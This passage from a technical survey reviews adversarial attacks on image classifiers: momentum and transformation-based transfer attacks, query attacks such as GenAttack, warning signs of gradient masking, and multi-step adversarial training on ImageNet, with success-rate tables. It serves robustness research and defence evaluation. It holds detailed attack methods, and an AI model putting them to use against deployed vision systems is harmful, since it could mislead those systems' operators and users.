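| Inception v3 | MI-FGSM | 15.1 | 15.2 | 7.8 |
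| Inception ResNet v2 | FGSM | 13.1 | 12.1 | 7.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | MI-FGSM | 26.1 | 20.9 | 15.7 |

The momentum attack's success rate was about 20 points higher than FGSM's against the undefended Inception v4, but only three or four points higher against the ensemble-trained models with the same source model. Inception ResNet v2 was a better source model, but most images still failed to fool any of the three ensemble-trained models.

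Tramèr and colleagues' strongest transferred attack corresponds to success rates of roughly 14%, 12% and 9% on the images each model had classified correctly. A momentum attack from a good single source model was therefore nearly twice as effective. If anything, this understates the gain, since images that all seven models classify correctly are probably easier than average.

### Attacking several networks at once

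A perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. To attack $K$ networks together, Dong et al. average their logits, which are the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \ell_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

They then run MI-FGSM on the ordinary loss of this combined model. One could instead average the networks' probabilities or losses. With three undefended networks as sources and a fourth as the target, averaging logits transferred best every time. For example, MI-FGSM fooled a held-out Inception v3 on 87.9% of images with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

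Dong et al. attribute this to logits carrying finer detail about the networks' outputs. A more specific reason may lie in the gradients. Suppose one source network already misclassifies the image and gives the right class a probability of 0.05, while another is still 99% sure of it. With averaged losses, the gradient of each network's loss with respect to the right class's score has size 0.95 in the first network and 0.01 in the second, so the attack is mostly directed at the network it has already fooled. Averaging the logits instead gives one combined probability, so both scores get the same gradient. Kurakin et al. report that two other competition teams dealt with this problem by leaving some networks out of some steps. One of these teams had noticed that an undefended network contributes little once the attack has fooled it.

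For each ensemble-trained model, Dong et al. attacked the other six networks in their study together. These six included the other two ensemble-trained models. The v3-ens3 and v3-ens4 models have the same architecture and nearly the same training, so an attacker who has one of them knows a lot about the other. Taken alone, the result could have meant only that defended networks share weaknesses.

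In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran the same three attacks with four undefended networks as the only sources. The table lists their success rates beside those of Dong et al., in percent at $\epsilon = 16$.

| Sources | Attack | v3-ens3 | v3-ens4 | IRv2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six networks, two of them ensemble-trained | FGSM | 15.4 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
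| | I-FGSM | 18.6 | 18.7 | 9.9 |
| | MI-FGSM | 37.6 | 40.3 | 23.3 |
| Four undefended networks | FGSM | 15.8 | 15.1 | 8.9 |
| | I-FGSM | 19.1 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| | MI-FGSM | 39.7 | 35.5 | 23.8 |

The two halves of the table agree closely, although the images differed, one source was a 101-layer ResNet instead of a 152-layer one, and the attack took 10 steps instead of 20. The ensemble-trained sources evidently added little. An attacker with only ordinary networks could fool v3-ens3 on about 40% of images. One of those networks, Inception v3, had supplied perturbations for training all three models.

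A small experiment from the competition gave almost the same result. Yerkebulan Berdibekov ran his modified Carlini–Wagner attack on seven undefended networks, and v3-ens3 misclassified 38.1% of the images and IRv2-ens 23.8%. The sample was small, so each figure is uncertain by several points. He also did not use MI-FGSM, which suggests that its formula is not the only way to get this kind of transfer. (The original Carlini–Wagner attack uses the Adam optimiser, which keeps a running average of gradients, so the two methods may have more in common than they seem to.)

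### Why several sources had not helped before

Tramèr and colleagues had also attacked several networks at once, and found it no stronger than attacking them one at a time. Their strongest method was FGSM, which gains almost nothing from extra sources in Dong et al.'s results. FGSM's success rates on v3-ens3, v3-ens4 and IRv2-ens were 14.6%, 13.2% and 7.5% with the best single undefended source, and 15.4%, 15.0% and 6.4% with six sources.

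FGSM is weak mainly because a linear estimate is poor over such a long step, and averaging more networks doesn't fix this. With six source networks, FGSM fooled the combined source model itself on only 33% to 36% of images, while the iterative attacks succeeded on more than 99%.

I-FGSM does benefit from multiple sources. Its best single-source success rates were 9.3%, 8.9% and 6.2%, and using six sources roughly doubled the first two. But it started so far behind FGSM that it ended up only three or four points ahead. Even if the iterative attacks used by Tramèr and colleagues had improved this much, their worst-case figures would have changed little. Momentum made an iterative attack competitive even when it used a single source, and several sources improved it further. Their tests included no such attack.

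How the networks were combined could explain some of the remaining difference. On undefended targets, averaging logits instead of losses improved I-FGSM by 3 to 11 points. The comparison is imperfect because Dong et al. took 10 steps in their single-source tests and 20 in their six-source tests against the ensemble-trained models.

### The winning attack in the competition

The winning non-targeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on a weighted average of the logits of eight models. These were four undefended networks, the three ensemble-trained models and v3-adv, the Inception v3 trained with single-step adversarial training. The first seven had equal weights, and v3-adv had a quarter of the weight of each.

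The attack fooled the competing defences on 78.2% of images on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. This result is a weak measure of transfer to ensemble-trained networks, because the attack used their gradients directly and many of the defences contained IRv2-ens. At least one defence limited the attack's success rate to 13.6%.

The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, did almost as well on average (77.7%) and much better in the worst case (34.1%). At each step he averaged gradients over random projective transformations of the image, which mimic looking at it from slightly different angles. He also tested the attack on held-out models, where it fooled v3-ens3 on 62.8% of images and v3-ens4 on 58.1%, well above the rates in the MI-FGSM tests. However, his source models included IRv2-ens and v3-adv. He also picked images that Inception v3 classifies correctly, so the targets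 would have misclassified some of them without an attack.

### Looser limits and chosen targets

Dong and colleagues also report that MI-FGSM with six sources had success rates of 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4% against the three models, far above those in their main test. These figures come from an appendix where the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which can be up to $16\sqrt{N}$ for an image with $N$ pixel values. The root-mean-square change can therefore be 16 while individual pixels change by far more. Every perturbation that obeys the per-pixel limit of 16 also obeys this looser one.

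These figures therefore don't measure how well the training worked within its own per-pixel limit. The six sources again included the other two ensemble-trained models, but they weren't needed, since Inception ResNet v2 alone gave 62.7%, 57.7% and 58.8% under the same Euclidean limit. The looser limit probably accounts for most of the increase.

Attacks that aim for a particular wrong class rarely transferred to the ensemble-trained models. With six source models and $\epsilon = 48$, three times the usual limit, targeted MI-FGSM reached the intended class on 0.5%, 0.9% and 0.2% of images, compared with 11% to 18% for undefended models. These low rates are little evidence of safety in general, since an attacker who only wants an error doesn't need to target a class.

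### Transforming the image at every step

Later attacks kept the momentum but changed the image or the gradient before each update, so that the perturbation would depend less on the image's exact position and scale in the source network. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared the main ones by adding each to MI-FGSM and using the same four undefended source networks.

| Attack | v3-ens3 | v3-ens4 | IRv2-ens |
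|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 39.7 | 35.5 | 23.8 |
| With input diversity | 56.3 | 50.7 | 36.4 |
| With translation invariance | 61.3 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| With scale invariance | 78.5 | 74.4 | 60.4 |
| With all three | 92.1 | 90.2 | 86.6 |

Input diversity resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size before computing the gradient, here with a probability of one half at each step. It raised the attack's success rate on v3-ens3 from 39.7% to 56.3%. Cihang Xie and several of his co-authors on this attack had used nearly the same operation in their competition defence, which came second. The operation disrupts perturbations that fit one exact position of the image, so using it while computing a perturbation prevents that fit.

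With translation invariance, the attack uses a perturbation meant to work on slightly shifted copies of the image. A convolutional network responds to a shifted image in nearly the same way, so the gradient for a shifted copy is approximately a shifted copy of the original gradient. The attack can therefore average over shifts by blurring a single gradient with a 7-by-7 Gaussian filter before taking the sign, instead of computing a gradient for every shift, which would be slow.

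The blur also removes high-frequency detail and leaves a low-frequency perturbation made of broader patches, which may matter more than the shifts. For example, if five pixels in a row have gradients 3, −1, 2, −1 and 3, their signs alternate, so an ordinary step produces a fine up-and-down pattern. Replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour gives 1.25, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, so all five pixels now move up.

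Blurring seems to help attacks on the ensemble-trained models in particular. With Inception v3 as the only source, it raised the success rate on v3-ens3 from 13.4% to 24.3%, but on the undefended Inception v4 only from 44.5% to 47.0%. A plausible reason, which this comparison does not test directly, is that the training perturbations all came from unblurred gradients, so the models learned to resist fine patterns more than coarse ones.

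Scale invariance averages the gradients of five copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. It did best of the three in this comparison but needs five gradients per step. A related attack randomly rescales the image's frequency components. When Wang, Chen and colleagues added it to the other three transformations, with Inception v3 as the only source, success on IRv2-ens rose from 45.2% to 78.5%.

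Wang, Lin and colleagues also improved momentum itself, replacing the gradient at each step with the average gradient at 11 points along the direction of the previous step's average gradient. Using the four undefended sources and no image transformations, this attack fooled v3-ens3 on 69.0% of images. With all three transformations, it fooled the three models on 97.4%, 96.1% and 94.1% of images.

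### What the 98.6% averages over

Wang, Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.6% and conclude that their transfer attack performs about as well as a white-box attack. Their method first takes five trial steps, each ten times the normal size. It keeps only the accumulated gradient from these steps and uses it to start the real attack, so the first real steps already have a stable direction.

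The average covers seven networks, four of which are the sources. Success rates on those four are between 99.8% and 100%, as expected, since the attack has their gradients. The rates on the three ensemble-trained models are 98.0%, 97.2% and 95.0%, an average of 96.7%. Including the sources therefore raises the average by about two points, but the conclusion holds for these three targets. The same attack without the trial steps reached 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6%.

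The conclusion doesn't extend to every adversarially trained network. In another test with the same sources, the same attack fooled an undefended Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, on 90.1% of images, but an adversarially trained Swin-B on only 21.8%. An adversarially trained ResNet-101 was wrong on 28.6%. The two defended networks may misclassify some of those images even without an attack.

Tramèr and colleagues had offered a bound that limits the error under future attacks only if those attacks are not "much stronger" than the training attacks. The 2022 attack did not meet this condition. FGSM from four undefended networks fooled IRv2-ens on 8.9% of images, while the 2022 attack, from the same four architectures at the same $\epsilon$, fooled it on 95.0%. If the first figure roughly represents the training attacks, the discrepancy term in the bound must be at least about 0.86. The term's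 maximum is 1, so the bound remains valid but rules out almost nothing here.

The attackers did this by finding better ways to use the gradients of ordinary networks that were already public, without needing larger perturbations or better access. A defender in 2017 had no way to limit such improvements.

### Success rates in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The listed targets are eight undefended networks and five defences, and do not include v3-ens3, v3-ens4 or IRv2-ens. The table shows some of the results in percent, all from an undefended ResNet-50 source with $\epsilon = 16$. ViT is a vision transformer, and the denoiser is the defence that won the 2017 competition.

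| Attack | Inception v3 | ViT | Denoiser | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 17.7 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4 | 14.5 | 17.9 | 40.6 |
| Input diversity | 57.1 | 27.5 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| Translation invariance | 38.9 | 15.3 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| MEF | 91.4 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 60.9 |

MEF looks for perturbations whose neighbours also have a high loss, so that the attack still works on a slightly different network. OPS, the strongest attack in the table, combines image transformations with random changes to the perturbation. It fools the 2017 winner on 98.1% of images, using one ordinary network to compute the perturbations.

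The rates in the last column include the adversarially trained network's errors on clean images. Even the weakest attacks give a rate of about 40%, so most of that is probably ordinary error. MI-FGSM raises the rate by about one point and OPS by about 21, so OPS does harm this network, but far less than it harms the other three targets.

The benchmark also casts doubt on some claims of steady progress, because several later gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older attack that corrects each gradient using nearby points. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame comparisons with weak baselines. Their averages include the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradients, much like the 98.6% figure, but the effect is smaller with 13 networks. Excluding that network lowers the average for OPS from 91.2% to 90.4% and for MI-FGSM from 38.3% to 33.1%.

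Attack papers still use the three ensemble-trained models. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) includes them among its defended targets, but wrongly describes v3-ens3 as an ensemble of three Inception v3 networks. v3-ens3 is a single network trained on perturbations from three sources, including itself. The error could lead a reader to attribute the model's behaviour to several networks voting.

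Their attack averages gradients over random changes of perspective, which they say earlier transfer attacks had overlooked. Huang's 2017 competition entry had already used random projective transformations, which belong to the same family. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the new attack fooled Inception v3 on 98.1% of images and ViT on 60.0%.

The ensemble-trained models now have limited value for testing new attacks. The best attack in the 2022 paper, using several source models, already succeeded on 97.4% to 98.9% of images, which leaves almost no room to measure an improvement. Tests with a single source model are a little more informative, since the paper's best success rates from Inception v3 were 92.4%, 91.3% and 83.2% on the three models. Results on these models are a misleading guide to adversarial training in general, because attacks that succeed on almost every image against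 them can still fail on most images against other adversarially trained networks.

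## Iterative and query attacks, and tests for masked gradients

Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only against attackers who transfer perturbations without querying the target. They regarded white-box security as the stronger property, but called black-box security "a reasonable and more tractable goal" for models in use. The later transfer attacks therefore refuted their claim. A white-box iterative attack that defeats the same networks does not contradict it, and a query attack tests a case it did not cover. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences presented as white-box robust at the ICLR 2018 conference. They left out ensemble adversarial training because Tramèr and colleagues had claimed only black-box robustness for it.

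Kannan and colleagues were less careful about the difference. They wrote that one-step training on ImageNet, even with ensembles, can be broken in both the white-box and the black-box case, but only the black-box half contradicts the original claim. They report a black-box attack that cut the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. (They give the same 47.1% as the black-box accuracy of their own defence, which may be a coincidence or a slip.)

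### White-box iterative attacks

Tramèr and colleagues left out their white-box iterative results, but Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report some for IRv2-ens in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. Their random resizing defense came second in the NIPS competition, and they also attacked the network without it. The table gives accuracies in percent on 5,000 images whose clean versions every network in their study classifies correctly.

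| Attack | Inception ResNet v2 | IRv2-ens |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\epsilon=2$ | 65.3 | 84.4 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon=5$ | 61.7 | 87.4 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon=10$ | 61.2 | 90.2 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.3 | 0.9 |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack iteratively search for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that changes the network's prediction. Neither limits how much a single pixel can change. Both almost always find adversarial examples by using the gradient of IRv2-ens, but their results don't show how far those examples are from the original image.

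Other tests did control the size of the perturbation. Berdibekov's joint attack at $\epsilon = 16$ had fooled v3-ens3 and IRv2-ens on nearly all images. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on v3-ens4 with perturbations of about 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, or 13 on the 0–255 scale. The attack made the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class on all 100 images. An attacker who has the parameters can therefore defeat each of the three public models.

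Under FGSM, IRv2-ens became more accurate as the perturbation grew. Label leaking can't explain this, because the network classifies every clean image in the test correctly, so FGSM would produce the same images if it used the predicted label. More likely, the gradient at the image poorly predicts the loss further away, even after ensemble training.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

A query attacker who receives class probabilities can compute the loss at any image, but not its gradient. The simplest substitute is a finite difference, which moves one pixel value up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the losses:

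$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x + h e_i) - J(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a change of 1 in pixel value $i$ alone. An Inception v3 image has 268,203 pixel values, so one complete estimate takes 536,406 queries. An early attack of this kind, ZOO, instead estimates and updates one randomly chosen value at a time, which takes two queries per step.

Estimating the gradient from queries instead of backpropagation doesn't by itself get around gradient masking, because an accurate estimate reproduces the misleading gradient. On the one-pixel classifier with the dip, a spacing of $h = 0.05$ gives $(0.4 - 0.6)/0.1 = -2$, the same wrong slope that FGSM uses. With $h = 0.5$, the two losses are 1.63 and 0.36, the estimate is $+1.27$, and the attack moves in the right direction. The spacing has to be wide enough to reach past the distorted region (here, more than about 0.11).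 Alternatively, the attack can take a random step first and estimate the gradient there, as Tramèr and colleagues suggested.

Some query attacks already use this wide spacing. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) describes two, NES and SPSA, that change all the pixels at once in random directions and estimate the whole gradient from the resulting losses. NES estimates the slope of the average loss over a region of nearby images. Averaging should smooth out a dip that is much narrower than this region.

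### GenAttack's population search

GenAttack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It keeps a small population of altered images and improves it by selection and random change. For a target class $t$ and a limit $\delta$ per pixel value, it works as follows:

1. Make six copies of the image and add random noise of up to $\delta$ to every pixel value.
2. Query the model on each copy and compute the copy's fitness, $\log p_t - \log \sum_{c \neq t} p_c$. A copy to which the model gives a 1% probability of class $t$ has a fitness of $-4.6$, and one with 2% has $-3.9$.
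3. Stop if the model assigns the fittest copy to class $t$. Otherwise, keep that copy unchanged for the next generation.
4. Fill the other five places with "children". For each child, draw two parents at random, with fitter copies more likely, and take every pixel value from one parent or the other.
5. Add random noise to some of each child's pixel values, clip the child back to within $\delta$ of the original image, and return to step 2.

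(The printed formula for mixing two parents takes pixels from each in proportion to its fitness. That can't be literally right, since both values are negative for most of the search and the formula would then favour the worse parent.)

GenAttack makes its search practical on ImageNet in two ways. It searches on a coarser grid and then enlarges the noise to the size of the image, so there are far fewer values to find. It also reduces the amount of random change whenever the best copy has not improved for 100 generations.

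The search only compares the model's outputs at different points in the permitted box, so a misleading slope at the clean image does not affect it. On the one-pixel classifier, with the loss as the fitness, there is an 82% chance that at least one of six random starting points lies above $+0.5$, where the loss exceeds 1.6.

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on 100 ImageNet photographs with $\delta = 0.05$ and at most a million queries per image. The attack was targeted, so it had to make the model predict a randomly chosen class for each photograph, which is harder than causing any error.

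| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | Median queries | Success on v3-ens4 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 | 6% | 3,584,623 |
| GenAttack without the two additions | 100% | 97,493 | 93% | 163,995 |
| GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 | 95% | 21,966 |

Ensemble training doubled the median number of queries among successful attacks, but the attack failed on only five of the 100 images. With a sample this small, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. By contrast, targeted momentum attacks computed on other networks had reached the intended class on less than 1% of images, even with perturbations almost four times as large. Those rates were low because targeted attacks are hard to transfer, not because v3-ens4 resisted targeted perturbations.

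ZOO's failure on v3-ens4 is weak evidence of masking, because ZOO also failed on 82% of the images when it attacked the undefended network. The failure mostly shows how inefficient one-pixel estimates are at this scale.

A second query attack, which counted any misclassification as a success, did even more damage. In *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020), it reduced the accuracy of v3-ens4 from 73.4% to 1.8% on 10,000 validation images, with $\epsilon = 16/256$ and at most 10,000 queries per image. The strongest transferred attack in the 2017 tests had reduced accuracy only to 66.6% with the same limit on perturbation size. The perturbations were more visible than those for the undefended Inception v3, so the defence still made the attack somewhat harder.

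A service could limit the number of queries or return only labels. GenAttack needs class probabilities, but some attacks, such as the Boundary attack, need only labels. The Boundary attack takes a random walk along the border between two classes, and Alzantot and colleagues estimate that it needs about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack on an undefended ImageNet model. Withholding the probabilities therefore means attackers need more queries, but it does not prevent attacks.

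### Five warning signs, applied to v3-adv

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine ICLR defences relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They distinguish this from the masking in networks such as v3-adv, which learn during training to point the gradient in the wrong direction. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Their paper lists five behaviours that suggest masking, and published results are enough to check v3-adv for most of them.

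An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, because it can correct its direction as it goes. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck, which is a sign of masked gradients. This sign is absent on v3-adv when the full Iter-LL attack is used, since that attack was far stronger than Step-LL. It appears weakly when the iterative attack has only two steps, since R+Step-LL then does better while computing only one gradient.

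Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, and when they do, it is a sign of masked gradients. This happens with v3-adv when both attackers use Step-LL. Adversarial examples made on any of the four other networks that Tramèr and colleagues tried caused a higher error rate on v3-adv than examples made with its own gradient. Even examples from IRv2-adv, which had the same kind of training, caused an error rate of 35.9%, about nine points higher than the white-box attack. When the white-box attacker uses Iter-LL instead, the white-box attack is stronger than the black-box ones.

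An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the photograph with a different one. If it fails, that is a sign of masked gradients. Iterative attacks with no limit would almost certainly succeed on v3-adv, since Kurakin and colleagues got an error rate of 98.5% on the 2016 model with $\epsilon$ of only 16, and a higher limit can only help the attacker. One-step attacks may still fail, since one of the MNIST networks trained on FGSM images got 43% of images right under FGSM with $\epsilon = 1$.

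Random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the permitted box. There seems to be no published test of this on v3-adv, where random search could add little because Iter-LL already leaves so few images correctly classified.

v3-adv's gradient is a poor guide to where its adversarial examples lie. For about 80% of the correctly classified images they tested, Tramèr and colleagues found no adversarial direction among those slightly aligned with the gradient. Yet Iter-LL at $\epsilon = 16$ fools the 2016 model on about 98% of the images it classifies correctly, so most of the 80% must have adversarial examples nearby, in directions that the gradient at the image does not indicate.

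Finally, a larger $\epsilon$ should make an attack more successful, and it is a sign of masked gradients when it doesn't. In the 2016 results, a larger $\epsilon$ made Iter-LL more successful but not Step-LL, so the sign appeared only under the one-step attack. The ordinary Inception v3 also showed this sign under Step-LL, so it can't distinguish a network with learned masking from an undefended one when the attack is one-step.

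Under one-step attacks, v3-adv shows two clear signs of gradient masking. Transferred perturbations do more harm than its own, and a larger $\epsilon$ does not make the attack more effective. Under a full iterative attack, v3-adv shows neither sign. The signs indicate that an attack is too weak to measure robustness, so they appear with Step-LL but not with Iter-LL, which is strong enough.

### When the signs are not enough

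A defence without these signs may still fail. One version of the paper by Athalye and colleagues lists only four, leaving out the one about larger $\epsilon$, and reports that every masking defence they knew of shows at least one. The other lists all five and warns only that they may not cover every case. Both also call for an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works.

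Xie and colleagues defended their networks by randomly resizing and padding each input. With this defense, IRv2-ens correctly classified 98.8% of images from a Carlini–Wagner attack that ignored the resizing. They dismissed an attack on all 12,528 resizing and padding patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged gradients over randomly sampled patterns, which reduced the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 with the same defense to 0.0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$, about 8 on the 0–255 scale. They did not report results for IRv2-ens with this defense, but the same method would probably defeat it too, since that network has almost no white-box robustness of its own.

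Automatic test suites later did much of this work, but masking can make their results misleading too. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the denoiser on adversarial images for at most one epoch, with a very low learning rate. The denoiser's output stayed close to its input, and every part of the combined network was differentiable.

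They also built ensembles of three such networks, with one network picked at random each time the ensemble computes a prediction or gradient. The table gives accuracies in percent for versions based on ResNet-18, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10 and $4/255$ on ImageNet. Square is the query attack in AutoAttack. The adapted attack takes the classifier's gradient as if the denoiser were not there.

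| Network | Clean | 50-step PGD | Square | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, random choice of three | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |
| ImageNet, single | 70 | 68 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, random choice of three | 70 | 68 | 48 | 0 |

The single networks show clear signs of gradient masking. Square, an attack that uses no gradient, succeeds against them even when 50 gradient steps fail. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under gradient attacks also stayed above zero at $\epsilon = 1$, which lets the attacker replace the entire image. AutoAttack would expose the masking because it includes Square.

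Choosing a network at random weakens that check. A query attack compares the model's outputs on slightly different images, but now the outputs may differ because different networks produced them. Dong, Fu and colleagues also found that randomised defences generally resist query attacks better. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning and recommends a version that contains only gradient attacks, which masking defeats.

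Boytsov and colleagues added Square to that version, and their best ImageNet ensemble still scored 63%. The leading model on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, had 59.6% at the time. The adapted attack reduced the ensemble to 0%. The sample was only 200 images, but that hardly matters for a drop this large.

The classifiers in another CIFAR-10 ensemble were adversarially trained with $\epsilon = 2/255$. Gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy, and adding the black-box Square attack lowered this only to 90.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Checking whether black-box attacks beat white-box ones would therefore have shown almost no sign of masking, but perturbations computed without the denoisers left only 18.2% accuracy.

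Randomness alone doesn't explain these scores. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three different architectures without denoisers, AutoAttack worked well, reducing the ensembles' accuracy to slightly below their members' average under PGD.

Another defence from 2024, "ensemble everything everywhere", adds noise to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It passed one of the informal checks. When its developers ran an unlimited attack from a blank image towards a class such as "cat", the result had cat-like features, which suggested the gradients were useful. Under AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 8/255$, its accuracy was 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

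In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.3% on 100 test images. Plain PGD with 500 steps alone brought it down to 34.6%, below AutoAttack's figure. Their main change was to attack a version of the defence that combined predictions with a simple average, then start from the resulting images when attacking the real defence. They also averaged gradients over the random noise and restarted the last stage several times.

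They found two tests that would have exposed the problem earlier. One is to plot the loss around an image, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for v3-adv. Here, the plot was full of spikes that would trap an attack following the gradient.

The other tests check the attack instead of the defence. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the permitted distance, then runs the original attack on this altered network. An adequate attack should succeed every time. The code from the defence's own evaluation succeeded on only 60% of the images, so it missed adversarial examples that Zhang and colleagues knew existed.

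## Multi-step training on ImageNet

The direct way to fix a weak training attack is to use a stronger one. With an attack that takes many steps, a small bump in the loss next to the image no longer determines where the perturbation ends up. Kurakin and colleagues tried multi-step training in 2016 without success. Mądry and colleagues then made it work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but whether it could work on ImageNet remained an open question.

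### Adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on images from a ten-step PGD attack that aimed for a particular wrong class each time. They used 53 machines, each with one P100 graphics card. Fifty machines supplied the gradients for each update and three served as backups. With 32 images per machine, each update used 1,600 images, the same number as in 2016. Training took about six days. They also tried letting each machine update the parameters without waiting for the others, but the gradients were then out of date and training converged poorly.

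Each training batch mixed clean and adversarial images, as in 2016. At $\epsilon = 16$, the PGD-trained network classified 3.9% of images correctly under the most harmful white-box attack tested. By the same measure, the 2016 model scored 1.5% and the ensemble-trained model 1.3%, so PGD training helped very little.

Kannan and colleagues then added a penalty, which they called adversarial logit pairing:

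$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary loss on the mixed batch, $f$ gives the network's class scores (logits), $\tilde{x}_i$ is the adversarial version of $x_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network gives "cat" and "dog" the scores 6 and 2 on a clean photograph of a cat, and 3 and 2 on the altered one. It predicts "cat" for both, and its loss on the altered image is only 0.31, but the squared difference between the two images' scores is 9. The penalty uses the fact that one image is an altered copy of the other, which their shared label doesn't indicate.

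With the penalty, accuracy under white-box attacks rose from 3.9% to 27.9%, and clean accuracy was 72%. But none of the test attacks took more than ten steps. Like the one-step objective, the penalty can fall because the training attack has become weak.

### A longer attack

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, showed that the defence failed against longer attacks. They first raised the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released, which already lowered accuracy considerably. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and predicted the attacker's chosen class on 98.6%. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

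Their plots suggest why short attacks had failed. Around some images, the loss was lower and bumpier than for an ordinary network, and the attack succeeded but needed more steps. Logit pairing had therefore produced a milder form of the 2016 model's gradient masking, slowing gradient attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the publicly released networks, but Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from unreleased ones. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, given a later reproduction by Xie and Yuille. They followed the published settings and got a ResNet-101 with 38.1% accuracy under a 10-step attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. They changed the optimiser, learning rate, random start, number of graphics cards and network depth one at a time, but accuracy under the 2,000-step attack never rose above 3.3%.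 It rose to 23.0% when they increased the training attack from 10 steps to 30.

The two groups also disagreed about using targeted attacks. Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks, citing advice from Athalye and colleagues that confusing two similar dog breeds is not a meaningful failure on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues, who include Athalye, replied that the advice applies to judging attacks. Forcing a model to give a chosen answer is harder than causing any error, so succeeding is good evidence that an attack works, but withstanding such an attack is weaker evidence that a defence does.

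### Thirty steps without clean images

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNets on images from a 30-step PGD attack that targeted random classes with $\epsilon = 16$. They started the attack at a random point in 80% of the batches and at the clean image in the rest. Unlike Kannan and colleagues, they trained only on adversarial images.

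Training with 30 attack steps takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. On 128 V100 graphics cards, with 4,096 images per update, training took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours, or about 6,700 card-hours, for a ResNet-152. The logit-pairing run used about 7,600 card-hours, though on older, slower cards, so the difference in results does not come simply from using more machines.

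Xie and colleagues noticed that a perturbation barely visible in the pixels causes strong activity in irrelevant parts of a network's intermediate features. They designed a new block that replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions, passes the result through a small convolution and adds it to the original features. They added four of these blocks to the network. An attacker can compute gradients through the blocks as through any other layer, so they do not hide the gradient.

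The denoising blocks helped, but most of the robustness came from the training. Under a 2,000-step attack, the ResNet-152 had 39.2% accuracy without the blocks and 42.6% with them. The table shows how the accuracy of ResNet-152 networks without the blocks changed as Xie and Yuille increased the number of steps in the test attack. All figures are accuracies in percent, with $\epsilon = 16$ and random target classes.

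| Training images | Steps in training | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 5 | 67.0 | 54.0 | 40.7 | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| Adversarial only | 30 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.6 | 39.2 |
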